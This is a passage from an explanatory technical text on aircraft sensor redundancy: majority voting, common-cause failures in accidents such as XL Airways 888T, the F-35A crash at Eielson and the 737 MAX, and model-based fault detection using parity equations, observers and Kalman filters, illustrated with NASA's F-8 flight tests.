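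When the counter reaches its limit, the voter excludes the vane and uses the other two, for instance by taking their mean of 5.0 degrees. The middle value was already correct, but exclusion prepares the system for a second fault. If the second vane later jumped to 19 degrees while the first broken vane still had a vote, the readings would be 4.9, 19.0 and 21.0, and the middle value would be 19.0. With the first broken vane excluded, the computer compares only 4.9 and 19.0 and can at least detect that one is wrong. Designers often make exclusion last for the rest of the flight so that an intermittent sensor can't keep returning, but this also keeps out any working sensor that the voter excluded by mistake.

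### Two, three and four channels

The number of channels (independent paths from a sensor to the computer) determines how many faults the system can survive:

| Channels | First fault | Second fault | Third fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Detects it but cannot isolate it | | |
| Three | Excludes the faulty channel and keeps working | Detects it but cannot isolate it | |
| Four | Excludes the faulty channel and keeps working | Excludes the faulty channel and keeps working | Detects it but cannot isolate it |

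The table applies to faults that arrive one at a time, with enough time between them for the voter to exclude each faulty channel. If two sensors go wrong together and agree with each other, they tie the vote in a set of four and win it in a set of three.

Two channels are enough for a function the aircraft can do without, because the computer can switch the function off when the channels disagree. An aircraft that can't fly without its controller needs at least three channels.

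Voting also assumes that every computer receives the same readings. A failing transmitter can produce a voltage halfway between a digital 0 and a digital 1, which one computer reads as 5 degrees and another as 21. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. If the other sensors read about 5 degrees, the first computer keeps the sensor and the second excludes it, although both are working properly. If another sensor fails later, the first computer still has a majority, while the second has two readings that disagree and has to switch off. To prevent this, the computers can exchange the values they received before they vote, but a faulty unit can also send different values to different computers during the exchange. Computer scientists proved around 1980 that surviving one such fault takes at least four participants, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty unit cannot forge.

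### When the majority is wrong

A voter checks whether sensors agree, but ice can make faulty sensors agree. Suppose two of the three vanes freeze in cruise, at 3.0 and 3.1 degrees. The true angle is also about 3 degrees, so all three readings match and comparing them can't reveal the fault. The aircraft then slows, and the true angle rises by half a degree per second towards 12. With the threshold and counter above, the voter excludes the third vane, the only working one, after about seven seconds, when the true angle is about 6.4 degrees. Its output then stays near 3 degrees up to the stall. Middle-value selection does worse than averaging here, since the mean of all three vanes would have been 6.0 degrees when the true angle was 12.

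In 2014, the computers on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain, discarded the reading from a working angle-of-attack vane because the other two vanes, which had stuck during the climb, gave matching readings. Airbus's computers lower the nose when the angle of attack exceeds a limit that varies with the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound). Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* gives the stuck vanes' false reading as 4.5 degrees and the limit at Mach 0.675 as 4.2 degrees. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the computers pitched the nose down.

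The descent lasted about a minute, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. After that the pilots could hold the aircraft level, but only by keeping the stick two-thirds of the way back. They then solved the problem by switching off the air-data unit connected to one of the stuck vanes, which removed one of the two false votes. The computers had already rejected the unit with the sound vane, so they had only one source left and changed to a simpler control law without the protection.

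The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first responded with an emergency procedure for crews. A later EASA directive, *Navigation*, dealt with replacing the sensors.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Two frozen vanes had already contributed to a fatal accident six years earlier, on 27 November 2008. An Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, with seven aviation professionals on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was carrying out checks before the handover. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the accident and its investigation by the BEA, the French bureau where both worked as investigators.

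Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the freshly painted aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, although the procedure required it. Tests later showed that a high-pressure jet could force a little water into a sensor's casing, enough to block the sensor once the water froze. Water got into at least two of the three sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. According to Albright's case study, which is based on the BEA's final report, the water froze at 32,000 feet, about 20 minutes after take-off. The vanes on two sensors stopped moving within about two minutes of each other, at almost identical angles.

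One of the planned checks was to slow down until the aircraft's protection against a high angle of attack took over. The pilots had no training for flights of this kind. After air traffic control refused some of their manoeuvres, they improvised this check at about 4,000 feet, on the approach to land. They reduced thrust and waited for the protection to act, but it did not, because the two frozen vanes still gave a cruise value. The same false values also caused the aircraft to display the wrong speeds for when the protection should have started.

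The stall warning then sounded, close to the angle at which the wing would actually stall. David and Sartorius take this as evidence that the third vane was working. Unlike the protection, the warning evidently did not need a majority, since a system that followed the majority would not have sounded it. A designer might reasonably base a warning on the highest of the three readings, because a false alarm is usually less harmful than a stall without warning.

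The captain responded to the warning by adding thrust and lowering the nose. Shortly afterwards the flight controls changed from normal law to direct law, in which the computers no longer trim the horizontal stabiliser (the large adjustable surface on the tail). The computers had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up while the aircraft was slowing, and it stayed there. As thrust and airspeed increased, the nose rose past 50 degrees. The aircraft climbed about 1,000 feet and then crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

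Another comparison may have caused the change to direct law. CONF iture and vilas (2015), two contributors to a pilots' forum, discuss a passage that appears to come from the BEA's final report. In it, the airspeeds from the first two air-data units diverge as the aircraft rolls at a high angle of attack, and the computers then reject all three units. This would fit a voter whose last two trusted sources disagree, but a forum quotation is weak evidence for such a detail.

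### Why common causes dominate

Simple arithmetic shows why one careless rinse can matter more than many ordinary sensor failures. Suppose that each of three sensors has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of failing in any hour. (This and the other numbers here are illustrative.) There are three ways to choose the two that fail, so the probability that two fail independently in the same hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

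or once in 33 million hours. A single sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, so voting has improved matters by a factor of about 3,300.

Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three together, such as ice, a bad maintenance procedure or a shared power supply. The probability of such a failure is

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

per hour, or once in a million hours. This is 33 times the figure for independent failures. The rare shared cause now accounts for about 97% of the occasions on which the majority is wrong.

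Adding a fourth identical sensor makes independent failures rarer but leaves the common-cause figure at 10⁻⁶. If each sensor becomes ten times as reliable and the shared portion stays at 1%, independent double failures become a hundred times rarer, but common-cause failures become only ten times rarer. In the original example, the common-cause share would have to fall to 0.03% for the two kinds of failure to be equally likely.

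The 1% is the weak point in this calculation. If common-cause failures occur once per million hours on average, a fleet could easily fly a million hours without one. A clean record over a few hundred thousand hours is therefore little evidence about the share, and engineers often have to estimate it by judgement.

The figure for independent failures is also too low when a fault can stay hidden, because it assumes that the voter detects the first failure within the hour. If the first failure can go unnoticed for 100 hours, each sensor has a 1% chance of failing in that period, and the chance that two fail is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. That is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is higher than the common-cause figure. When a vane freezes during a steady cruise, the fault can stay hidden, but for hours at most.

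### The F-35A at Eielson

Comparing sensors can also fail when every sensor is working. On 28 January 2025, an F-35A fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska because its landing-gear sensors indicated in flight that it was on the ground.

Each leg of the landing gear has a telescopic strut that compresses under the aircraft's weight on the ground and extends again in the air. Weight-on-wheels sensors detect whether the struts are compressed, and the flight computers use the readings to choose between a control law for the ground and one for flight. The Air Force's accident board reported that the aircraft had five of these sensors and that the ground law required three of them to indicate ground.

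*Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the jet taxied out at about 10:42 a.m., at roughly −18 °C, and waited 40 minutes while the crews of other jets dealt with minor problems. The hydraulic fluid in its landing gear was about 30% water and began to freeze. After take-off the nose gear did not retract properly, and when the pilot lowered it again, the wheel pointed left. He circled the airfield for about 50 minutes, part of that time on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer.

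They decided to try a touch-and-go, touching the runway and taking off again without stopping, hoping the contact would straighten the wheel. The first attempt, at 12:18, did not work, and the pilot made a second, faster one at 12:48. By then ice kept the left main strut from extending, as it already did in the nose and right struts. The computers switched to the on-ground law while the aircraft was flying at more than 250 miles per hour. The jet oscillated, the controls no longer worked as the pilot expected, and he ejected 372 feet above the runway, with minor injuries. The aircraft climbed to 3,205 feet, stalled and crashed, a loss of $196.5 million.

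The sensors tested within specification afterwards. They had measured the struts correctly, and the mistake was to infer from a compressed strut that the wheel was on the ground. Voting among strut sensors could not have corrected this, because the ice had made the inference false for all of them.

However, the board's account does not fully explain why the pilot lost control only after the second touch-and-go. The board reported that the nose and right-gear sensors already indicated ground after the first. If the two main legs carry equal numbers of sensors, the nose and right legs together have either three of the five (one on the nose and two on each main leg) or four (three on the nose and one on each main leg). A simple three-out-of-five rule would therefore have applied the on-ground law after the first touch-and-go, yet the pilot kept control for another half hour.

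Other accounts of the investigation describe a stricter condition. The magazine says the control law changed once all the gear sensors agreed, while the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash* refers to "all valid" sensors. The word "valid" could resolve the conflict. If the computers had already excluded one of the first three sensors, perhaps because it disagreed with the rest, only two votes for "ground" would have remained until the left strut froze. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. The evidence for the physical cause is much stronger, since investigators recovered the contaminated fluid from the landing gear and the left strut was the last to stick.

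Lockheed Martin had warned in April 2024 that weight-on-wheels sensors could cause control problems, particularly in extreme cold. The investigators concluded that the people on the call could have consulted this notice and advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection. Nine days after the crash, another F-35 landed uneventfully with the same kind of ice in its landing gear and its nose wheel turned to the left. This suggests that a full-stop landing could have worked on 28 January but doesn't prove it, because the air was warmer and that aircraft had spent less time outside.

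### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one on any given flight and did not compare the two. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack appeared too high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after the vane MCAS was using had read about 21 degrees too high. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, the left vane went to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. In both crashes, which killed 346 people in total, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose while the pilots tried to raise it.

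Comparing the readings of two vanes would have been enough to stop MCAS. The comparison could not have shown which vane was wrong, but pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the software only had to switch it off. Boeing's revised software, introduced for the aircraft's return to service in 2020, does so when the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees. They differed by about 21 degrees on the first flight and about 60 on the second.

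Switching off MCAS doesn't remove the other effects of a bad vane. As Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains, the computers also use the vanes to calculate airspeed and altitude, so a faulty one can corrupt both displays. It can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as happened in both accidents. With two vanes in disagreement, the pilots have to work out which side is wrong while the column shakes in their hands. Canada's regulator therefore insisted on a switch to silence it. (A false stall warning is usually better than a missing one, but not if it never stops.)

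European regulators asked for another source of angle-of-attack information. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up* describes it as a synthetic sensor, a value derived from five aircraft parameters that the system constantly compares with both vanes. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026), which summarizes the regulator's announcement, mentions an "enhanced angle of attack sensor". Either phrase could give the impression that the aircraft now votes among three sensors.

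Boeing describes five software monitors that check whether each of the two existing vanes behaves as it should at particular moments. At take-off, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the nose comes up, then return to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. Another monitor checks whether a vane has swung to a very high angle and lost the electric current to its heater, which can happen when a bird hits it. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" for the left or right side.

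These checks can identify the faulty vane even when there are only two, because each vane must pass on its own. A vane that read 21 degrees too high, as on the Lion Air flight, should fail the second check. But a vane that moves normally at take-off and freezes two hours later would pass all three checks that Boeing describes. A continuous comparison with a synthetic value, as in Aviation Week's account, could detect the freeze once the true angle changed, even if both vanes had frozen together. Whether the final design can do this depends on the other two monitors.

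Boeing's test evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Its engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous 737 generation for vane failures and report that the new monitors would have caught every one. Boeing does not give the number of failures or false alarms. If there were 30 failures, for example, catching all of them would still be statistically compatible with missing up to about 10% of future ones. A search of past records is also weak evidence that the monitors would catch a kind of failure that has not yet happened on a 737.

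The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737-10, the first model with the new system, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) explains the law under which this approval set deadlines for the rest of the MAX fleet. From October 2027, a newly built MAX cannot receive an airworthiness certificate without the new system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2029, no MAX may operate without them. The deadlines also cover the smaller 737-7, which the FAA had approved in August with updated flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026).

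### Dissimilar sensors and their costs

The best defence against a common cause is to compare sensors that work on different principles. Water in the casing can freeze a vane, but it doesn't affect an accelerometer inside the fuselage. On the F-35 at Eielson, airspeed and radar height could both have indicated that the aircraft was flying when the frozen struts indicated that it was on the ground. In the earlier calculation, if different sensors share 0.1% of their failures instead of 1%, the common-cause failure rate drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

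The voter must also account for which sensors are alike. If an aircraft has two vanes and one sensor of another kind, each with one vote, two frozen vanes still outvote the third sensor. A more cautious designer would treat the vanes as one source whenever the same cause could make both fail. A disagreement between the vanes and the third sensor would then be one vote against one, so the computer could detect the fault but not tell which source was wrong. To keep working after such a fault, the aircraft needs a third kind of sensor or other evidence about which kind to trust.

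Different sensors also disagree more when nothing is wrong. Suppose that a vane has a typical random error of 0.5 degrees and an alternative source has one of 2 degrees. If the designer sets the threshold at three times the typical difference between them, two vanes need a threshold of

3 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2.1 degrees

and a vane paired with the alternative source needs

3 × √(0.5² + 2²) = 6.2 degrees.

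Comparing a vane with an alternative source is better for catching two vanes that have frozen together, but it will miss a 4-degree error that comparing two vanes would catch. An aircraft with two vanes and an alternative source can make both comparisons, but this requires more software and creates more ways to raise a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to computers. Identical processors running identical software will make the same mistake when they receive the same input, so a vote between them will not detect it. The Boeing 777 therefore has three different types of processor in each of its three primary flight computers. This protects against a design error in one processor, but not against a mistake in the requirements that all of them implement. At Eielson, three different computers would all have applied the wrong control law if they shared the rule that a compressed strut means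 "on the ground".

Dissimilar equipment adds expense and work for as long as the aircraft is in service. Engineers have to test and certify every type separately, airlines have to stock different spare parts, and technicians have to learn more procedures, any of which can be wrong. More components also mean more failures in total, even if fewer of them are dangerous.

Extra conditions can also make a control system miss a real change of state. If the F-35's on-ground law also required the radar to measure a height of zero, a radar failure after a normal landing could leave the aircraft in its flight law on the runway. A speed condition might be a better compromise. It could prevent the computers from entering the on-ground law above the highest speed at which the aircraft ever rolls on its wheels, but a faulty airspeed reading could then block a correct change of law.

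Separate sensors may also share more causes of failure than their designers expect. A vane and a pitot tube work on different principles, but both stick out into the same icing cloud, and their heaters may depend on the same electrical supply. Varying the maintenance can help with some other common causes, such as the calibration procedure behind the B-2 crash. If a different technician services the third sensor on a different day, one unprotected rinse or bad calibration is less likely to affect all three. This costs far less than a new type of sensor, but it doesn't protect against weather.

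## Checking sensors against a model of the vehicle

Most aircraft already carry dissimilar sensors that measure physically related quantities. For example, the pitch rates from a gyro must add up over time to the change in pitch attitude, and a wing at a given airspeed and angle of attack must produce a certain lift. Analytical redundancy uses these relationships to check the sensors against each other. It needs software instead of extra sensors, so it adds almost no weight, but errors in the model of the vehicle can make the checks wrong.

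### When a model can separate motion from error

A single reading cannot separate the true value from the error, but a model of how the true value changes lets a second reading add an equation without adding an unknown. Suppose that a quantity follows

x(k+1) = a x(k)

where k counts the readings, and that the sensor has a constant bias b. If the quantity starts at x, the first two readings are

y(0) = x + b

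y(1) = a x + b

The coefficients of x and b form the observability matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (a, 1). The equations have a single solution only if the determinant of this matrix, 1 − a, is not zero. If a is 0.5 and the readings are 5 and 3, the starting value was (5 − 3) / (1 − 0.5) = 4 and the bias is 1. If a is 1, the true value never changes and every reading is x + b, so taking more readings doesn't help separate x from b.

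When a is close to 1, the real value changes slowly, so it looks like a bias. A solution still exists, but noise can swamp it. With two readings, the typical error in the calculated x is √2 / (1 − a) times the sensor noise, which is 2.8 times for a = 0.5 and 141 times for a = 0.99. For a = 0.99, ten readings reduce the error to about 12 times the noise, and a hundred reduce it to about half the noise, but the model then has to be right over all hundred readings. Even a small mistake in the model can cause a large error. If the real a is 0.995 and the computer uses 0.99, it will attribute half of the real value to bias when it calculates x from two noise-free readings.

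The pitch rate in the earlier damper example falls to 37% of its starting value in a second, so a gyro bias is easy to separate from it. The altitude and speed of a trimmed aircraft can hold steady for minutes, which makes *a* nearly 1 and a sensor bias hard to separate from the real value. Knowing the pilot's command doesn't help in this simple model, because the computer subtracts the command's effect from both readings and the same two unknowns remain.

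Unknown wind makes sensor errors harder to identify. Suppose an aircraft flies north with an indicated airspeed of 100 metres per second and a satellite-navigation ground speed of 95. There could be a headwind of 5 metres per second, or the air could be still and the airspeed sensor could read 5 too high. If the wind and the bias are constant, waiting doesn't distinguish them, but turning round does. At the same indicated airspeed, the headwind becomes a tailwind and the ground speed rises to 105, whereas with a biased sensor and no wind it stays at 95. This works only if the wind stays the same during the turn. If the wind can change freely between readings, each reading adds an unknown wind speed as well as an equation, so the bias still can't be determined.

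### Three ways to form a residual

Take an aircraft climbing with its wings level at 100 metres per second. Its pitch attitude is 5 degrees and its angle of attack is 3, so in still air its path slopes upwards at 2 degrees and it gains 3.5 metres per second:

vertical speed = airspeed × sin(pitch − angle of attack)

A parity equation rearranges such a relation so that the result is zero when every sensor is right:

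r = angle of attack − pitch + arcsin(vertical speed / airspeed)

Here r = 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. If the vane reads 4 degrees too high, the residual is 4 degrees. If the airspeed reads 10 metres per second too high, the residual is −0.2 degrees, and the same error in level flight would give a residual of zero. Which faults can be detected with this equation therefore depends on the manoeuvre.

Chow and Willsky gave parity equations a general form in the 1980s. The computer stacks several successive readings into one vector Y and subtracts the effect of known commands. What remains is O x(0) plus noise and faults, where O is the observability matrix for the state alone. The designer then finds a row of weights v for which vO = 0, and the residual is

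r = vY

The unknown state cancels out, whatever its value. In the example with x and b, the weights are −a and 1, and the residual is y(k+1) − a y(k) = (1 − a) b. The factor 1 − a appears again, so when a is 1, a constant bias does not change the residual. A bias that begins suddenly then appears in the residual at full size for only one reading.

An observer runs the model alongside the vehicle and nudges it towards the measurements:

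x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k), with r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u the commands, and L the gain that sets how strongly each residual corrects the estimate. A and B describe how the vehicle moves, and C relates its state to the readings.

In the climbing aircraft, an observer could update its estimate of the angle of attack from *changes* in pitch and flight path and correct it with the vane. Suppose it does this ten times a second with L = 0.1. If the vane jumps by 4 degrees, the residual starts at 4 and shrinks by a tenth at each reading. After 2.2 seconds it is below 0.4, because the estimate has moved toward the faulty reading and is now 3.6 degrees too high. A frozen vane is even harder to detect. If the true angle rises from 3 to 12 degrees at half a degree per second, the parity residual grows to −9 degrees, but the observer's residual never exceeds half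 a degree in size. A smaller L would make the estimate follow the faulty vane more slowly, but it would also let errors in the other sensors build up. It would be better to include the absolute pitch and flight-path angle in the observer, as the parity equation does.

A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the expected sizes of the errors. Its residual, the innovation, comes with a scale:

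ν = y − C x̂, with expected covariance S = C P Cᵀ + R

P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the sensor. If the filter predicts the angle of attack to within 0.3 degrees and the vane's noise is 0.4 degrees, the innovation should typically be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 degrees. An innovation of 4 degrees is eight times the expected size. When the model and noise levels are right, innovations average zero and each is unrelated to the last, so a persistent offset indicates that something is wrong.

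The offset can also come from errors in the model. Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, describes work by Leininger showing that these errors appear as biases in the innovations. Leininger changed the dynamics of a simulated engine model by 10% and used a statistical test to estimate the resulting bias and remove it. This worked in simulation, but any procedure that removes slow biases can also remove the bias caused by a slow sensor drift, unless something else distinguishes drift from model error.

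The choice among the three forms matters less than the choice of physical relations. For linear systems, any fault-detection filter has an equivalent observer form, as Zolghadri notes in *Advanced model-based FDIR techniques for aerospace systems* (2012). For choosing the relations, Merrill describes a design method that ranks parity equations by how badly model errors affect them and uses the most reliable ones first.

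### Finding the faulty sensor

A single equation can detect a fault but cannot isolate it, because any of the sensors it uses could have caused the residual. Isolating the fault requires several residuals, each of which leaves out a different sensor.

The climbing aircraft has a second relation if it carries an accelerometer. The acceleration gives the lift, and the lift and airspeed together give the angle of attack at which the wing must be flying. There are now three values for this angle: one from the vane, one from the flight path (pitch and vertical speed), and one from the lift. Comparing them in pairs gives three residuals, and each cause changes its own set:

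| Cause | Vane against flight path | Vane against lift | Flight path against lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vane fault | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Pitch or vertical-speed fault | Changes | No change | Changes |
| Accelerometer fault | No change | Changes | Changes |
| Airspeed fault in level flight | No change | Changes | Changes |
| Updraft | Changes | No change | Changes |

The pattern isolates a faulty vane, but it cannot distinguish a pitch fault from a vertical-speed fault or, in level flight, an airspeed fault from an accelerometer fault. In a 10-degree climb, an airspeed reading 10% too high would also shift the comparison of vane and flight path by almost a degree, which would help to identify the airspeed fault.

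Engineers use the same arrangement for actuators. Zolghadri gives the example of Microscope, a satellite with twelve small electric thrusters. Designers made a filter for it that responds to one thruster and is largely unaffected by the other eleven. In simulations with noise, delays and misaligned sensors, the method detected and isolated the thruster faults.

A control system can make faults harder to find by compensating for them. Venkataraman and Seiler, in *Model-Based Detection and Isolation of Rudder Faults for a Small UAS*, simulated a 7.4-kilogram drone with a rudder split into upper and lower halves, and jammed the upper half at 25 degrees. The drone yawed left and rolled right, but the controller quickly suppressed both motions and acted to bring the sideslip back to zero. After the first few seconds, a filter that checked only the drone's motion would have had little evidence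 of the fault. Their filter therefore also compares the controller's commands with those of a simulated healthy aircraft, since a controller holding a steady rudder command in straight flight must be opposing something.

### Gusts, and faults that resemble them

The main difficulty with checks based on the flight path is that moving air can look like a sensor error, as the last row of the table shows. If the climbing aircraft enters air rising at 5 metres per second and keeps the same pitch and angle of attack, its vertical speed increases by the same amount. The parity residual then rises by 2.9 degrees, although every sensor is right.

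Comparing the vane with the lift avoids this false alarm, because rising air changes the angle at which the air meets the wing, and both the vane and the lift respond. In the general form, if E describes how a gust changes the readings, the designer chooses weights v for which vE = 0 as well as vO = 0. Cancelling each unknown disturbance this way uses up one of the available equations.

A residual that is unaffected by gusts also cannot reveal any fault that changes the readings in the same way as a gust. A vertical-speed sensor that reads 5 metres per second too high has exactly the same effect as the updraft, as does a pitch reading that is 2.9 degrees too low. A fault may still differ from a gust in how long it lasts, because most gusts pass within seconds, though air flowing over mountains can rise steadily for minutes.

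When cancelling disturbances exactly would also hide too much of a fault's effect, designers compromise. Zolghadri describes a method that sets an upper limit on the effect of disturbances and a lower limit on the effect of faults at each relevant frequency. Both limits must hold for every model error within a stated range. If no filter meets them, the designer relaxes one and tries again. Because the limits must hold even in the worst case, this method tends to produce conservative filters that miss small faults.

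### The F-8 flight tests

Between 1979 and 1981, NASA flight-tested analytical redundancy on an F-8 fighter that it had converted to digital fly-by-wire control. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital* (Deckert, 1983) describes an algorithm meant to keep the aircraft flying after one of a pair of like sensors failed. The algorithm compared the two sensors directly to detect a fault, and used a model of physical relations only to decide which one to reject. The model therefore had to be accurate for only a few seconds at a time.

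The relations depended on the sensor. For a pitch gyro in wings-level flight, the residual was essentially

r = sum of (pitch rate × time step) − change in pitch attitude

so a gyro with a bias of 3 degrees per second built up a residual of 3 degrees in a second. For the angle-of-attack vanes, the computer calculated the lift and drag that each vane's reading implied and compared the result with the measured acceleration. For the forward and vertical accelerometers, it compared the accumulated acceleration with the change in speed through the air.

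Deckert's main precaution was to allow for normal errors. For every residual, he listed the sources of error to expect in a healthy aircraft, including misaligned sensors, scale-factor errors and changes of wind. The algorithm discounted the error these could cause and counted only the rest as evidence against a sensor. It gathered this evidence with a sequential test, which keeps sampling until one explanation is clearly more likely. The algorithm never rejected one sensor merely because the other looked sound.

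The pilot could inject false signals through the software in flight. These are the average times to isolate a bias with the aircraft near steady flight at Mach 0.6 and 6,100 metres:

| Sensor | Injected bias | Time to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | 0.3 s |
| Roll gyro | 7.5 degrees per second | 0.48 s |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 3 degrees | 0.54 s |
| Pitch gyro | 3 degrees per second | 0.9 s |
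| Vertical accelerometer | 0.3 g | 6.51 s |
| Forward accelerometer | 0.3 g | 7.26 s |

Until the algorithm isolated a fault, a controller relying on it would have used the average of the two sensors' readings, so a 3-degree vane fault would have put a 1.5-degree error into the control law for about half a second.

Unknown wind caused the two slow results. A false forward acceleration changes the residual in the same way as a wind shear, which changes the airspeed without accelerating the aircraft. The algorithm allowed for a shear equivalent to 0.155 g in smooth air and 0.31 g in turbulence, which was slightly more than the injected fault. Deckert thought the smooth-air allowance was too cautious and suggested reducing it, perhaps to zero.

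In another test, one gyro read half the true pitch rate. The two gyros disagreed during the first manoeuvre, but the rotation slowed before the algorithm could identify the faulty one, and the disagreement disappeared. The algorithm cleared the suspected fault and started again. In the next manoeuvre, it isolated the faulty gyro about a second after detecting the disagreement.

Deckert also examined what happened when the model was wrong. With the lift coefficient 10% too low, the algorithm still isolated a 3-degree vane fault in 0.6 seconds during a 3.4 g turn. In some other conditions, mostly at high angles of attack, it could not identify the faulty vane, but it never rejected the wrong one. Leaving the fault unresolved is much better than rejecting a working vane, though the pilot still doesn't know which vane to trust.

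The other sensors caused less predictable problems. The algorithm took 16 seconds to isolate a faulty vertical accelerometer in a 3 g turn, partly because one of the pitch gyros had a real scale-factor error of about 5%. In tight turns the algorithm sometimes had difficulty isolating that accelerometer. After long analysis, the team traced this to the two Mach meters, which shared their pressure openings and apparently both read 0.05 too low. The model used these readings as if they were correct. When the team removed the error from the recorded data and ran the algorithm again, it worked well.

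Two real failures occurred during the flights. When the electrical sensor in one vane failed, the algorithm identified the vane 24 seconds before the aircraft's regular software detected a problem. In the other case, one of the three computers failed and all the signals it supplied jumped to their negative limits. The algorithm rejected them all within 1.3 seconds.

These results are strong evidence that the method can work in a real aircraft, but they give little indication of how often it would fail. The algorithm ran in parallel and never controlled the F-8, most of the faults were artificial, and the programme included only about nine hours of flight, which Deckert considered too short to measure rates of false alarms and missed faults. He also warned that the painstaking tuning he had done for one aircraft would be impractical for a fleet if every aircraft or replacement sensor needed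 it.

### Jet engines

Analytical redundancy entered commercial service sooner in engines than in flight controls. According to Merrill, the first operational engine to use it was the Pratt & Whitney PW2037, which powers the Boeing 757. The engine's electronic control has two sensors for each of seven quantities: two shaft speeds, two pressures, two temperatures and the position of the thrust lever. As on the F-8, it first compares the two sensors in each pair. For both speeds and both pressures, it also calculates a third value from other measurements. If both sensors for one of these quantities fail, the control continues with the calculated value.

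The control uses the speed of the low-pressure shaft to estimate the speed of the high-pressure shaft and the two pressures, and it uses the speed of the high-pressure shaft to estimate that of the low-pressure shaft. These fixed relations leave out how the engine behaves while it accelerates, so they are easy to program and test but too rough to reveal small errors.

A related system on an F-15 shows the drawback of rough estimates. Its engine control compared the measured burner pressure with a calculated one, using a tolerance too wide to detect small faults. Merrill reports that the system raised no false alarms in a series of flights. In later flights, engineers deliberately introduced faults, and the control detected most of them but missed a simulated break in the burner-pressure line.

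NASA achieved much finer detection on an F100 fighter engine in a ground facility that reproduced conditions at altitude. The algorithm used six Kalman filters. Five were each based on the assumption that a different sensor had failed, and the sixth on the assumption that none had. The algorithm then compared how well each assumption explained the readings. Its engine model drew on linear models at 119 operating points. At subsonic and supersonic conditions, the algorithm detected biases in less than 0.1 seconds if they were large enough. The engineers determined the necessary size by increasing each fault until the algorithm caught it, so the result doesn't show what share of real faults it would catch.

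The engine test also checked the model directly. With all five engine sensors rejected, the control used only calculated values and still took the engine from idle to about 75% of full power and back. However, an engine is relatively easy to model because its shaft speeds, pressures and temperatures are tightly linked, and unknown wind affects it only at the intake.

### Air-data faults on recorded flights

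The flights of a small Tecnam P92 provide a more recent test with real measurements. Cartocci, Napolitano and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Case Study of Data-Driven Methods for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault*, built their model from flight recordings instead of aerodynamic theory. For each of 14 sensors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its reading from the others and from the positions of the controls. (A neural network can learn the same kind of prediction.)

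A fault in one sensor disturbs many of these predictions at once, because its reading is an input to the formulas for other sensors. If sensor i has an error f, the 14 residuals become

r = Δ + wᵢ f

where Δ is the normal modelling error and wᵢ a fixed pattern for that sensor. A computer isolates the fault by finding the pattern that best matches the residuals. This doesn't require a separate residual that ignores each sensor, but it does require patterns that differ by more than the modelling errors.

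Cartocci and colleagues used five flights to build the model and four others, totalling about two hours, to test it. They simulated faults by adding steps to the recorded readings. With errors of 2 degrees in angle of attack, 5 degrees in sideslip or 3 metres per second in airspeed, every method they compared identified the faulty sensor from single samples more than 80% of the time. By combining evidence over time, the methods isolated medium and large faults within 3 to 4 seconds. They usually failed to identify faults about as large as the normal modelling error.

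Real performance would probably be somewhat worse. Cartocci and colleagues began timing as if a separate system had detected each fault at once. They left out take-off, the first part of the climb, the final descent and landing, when the flaps change the aerodynamics. They also chose the inputs to each formula by seeing which combination worked best on the test flights, so those flights were not a fully independent test. Still, their use of recorded data is valuable. They point out that these methods give close to perfect results on simulated data, and the small faults they missed on recorded flights show how much those results depend on having a perfect model.

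### Calculated values in airliners

The Airbus A380 uses a model-based check to detect unwanted oscillation of a control surface. A defect in the electronics that drive an actuator can make the surface swing back and forth, which loads the structure and could excite its natural vibrations. The check predicts the actuator's position from the command and subtracts this from the measured position to get a residual. When the pilot or autopilot moves the surface, the predicted and measured positions change together, so the residual stays small. If the surface swings by 1 degree each way while the command is steady, the oscillation appears in the residual.

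Checking an actuator is much easier than checking an airspeed sensor, because the computer has the exact command and needs a model of only one actuator instead of the whole aircraft and the air around it. Zolghadri explains that, besides improving safety, detecting control-surface faults earlier limits the loads they can cause, so designers can make the structure lighter.

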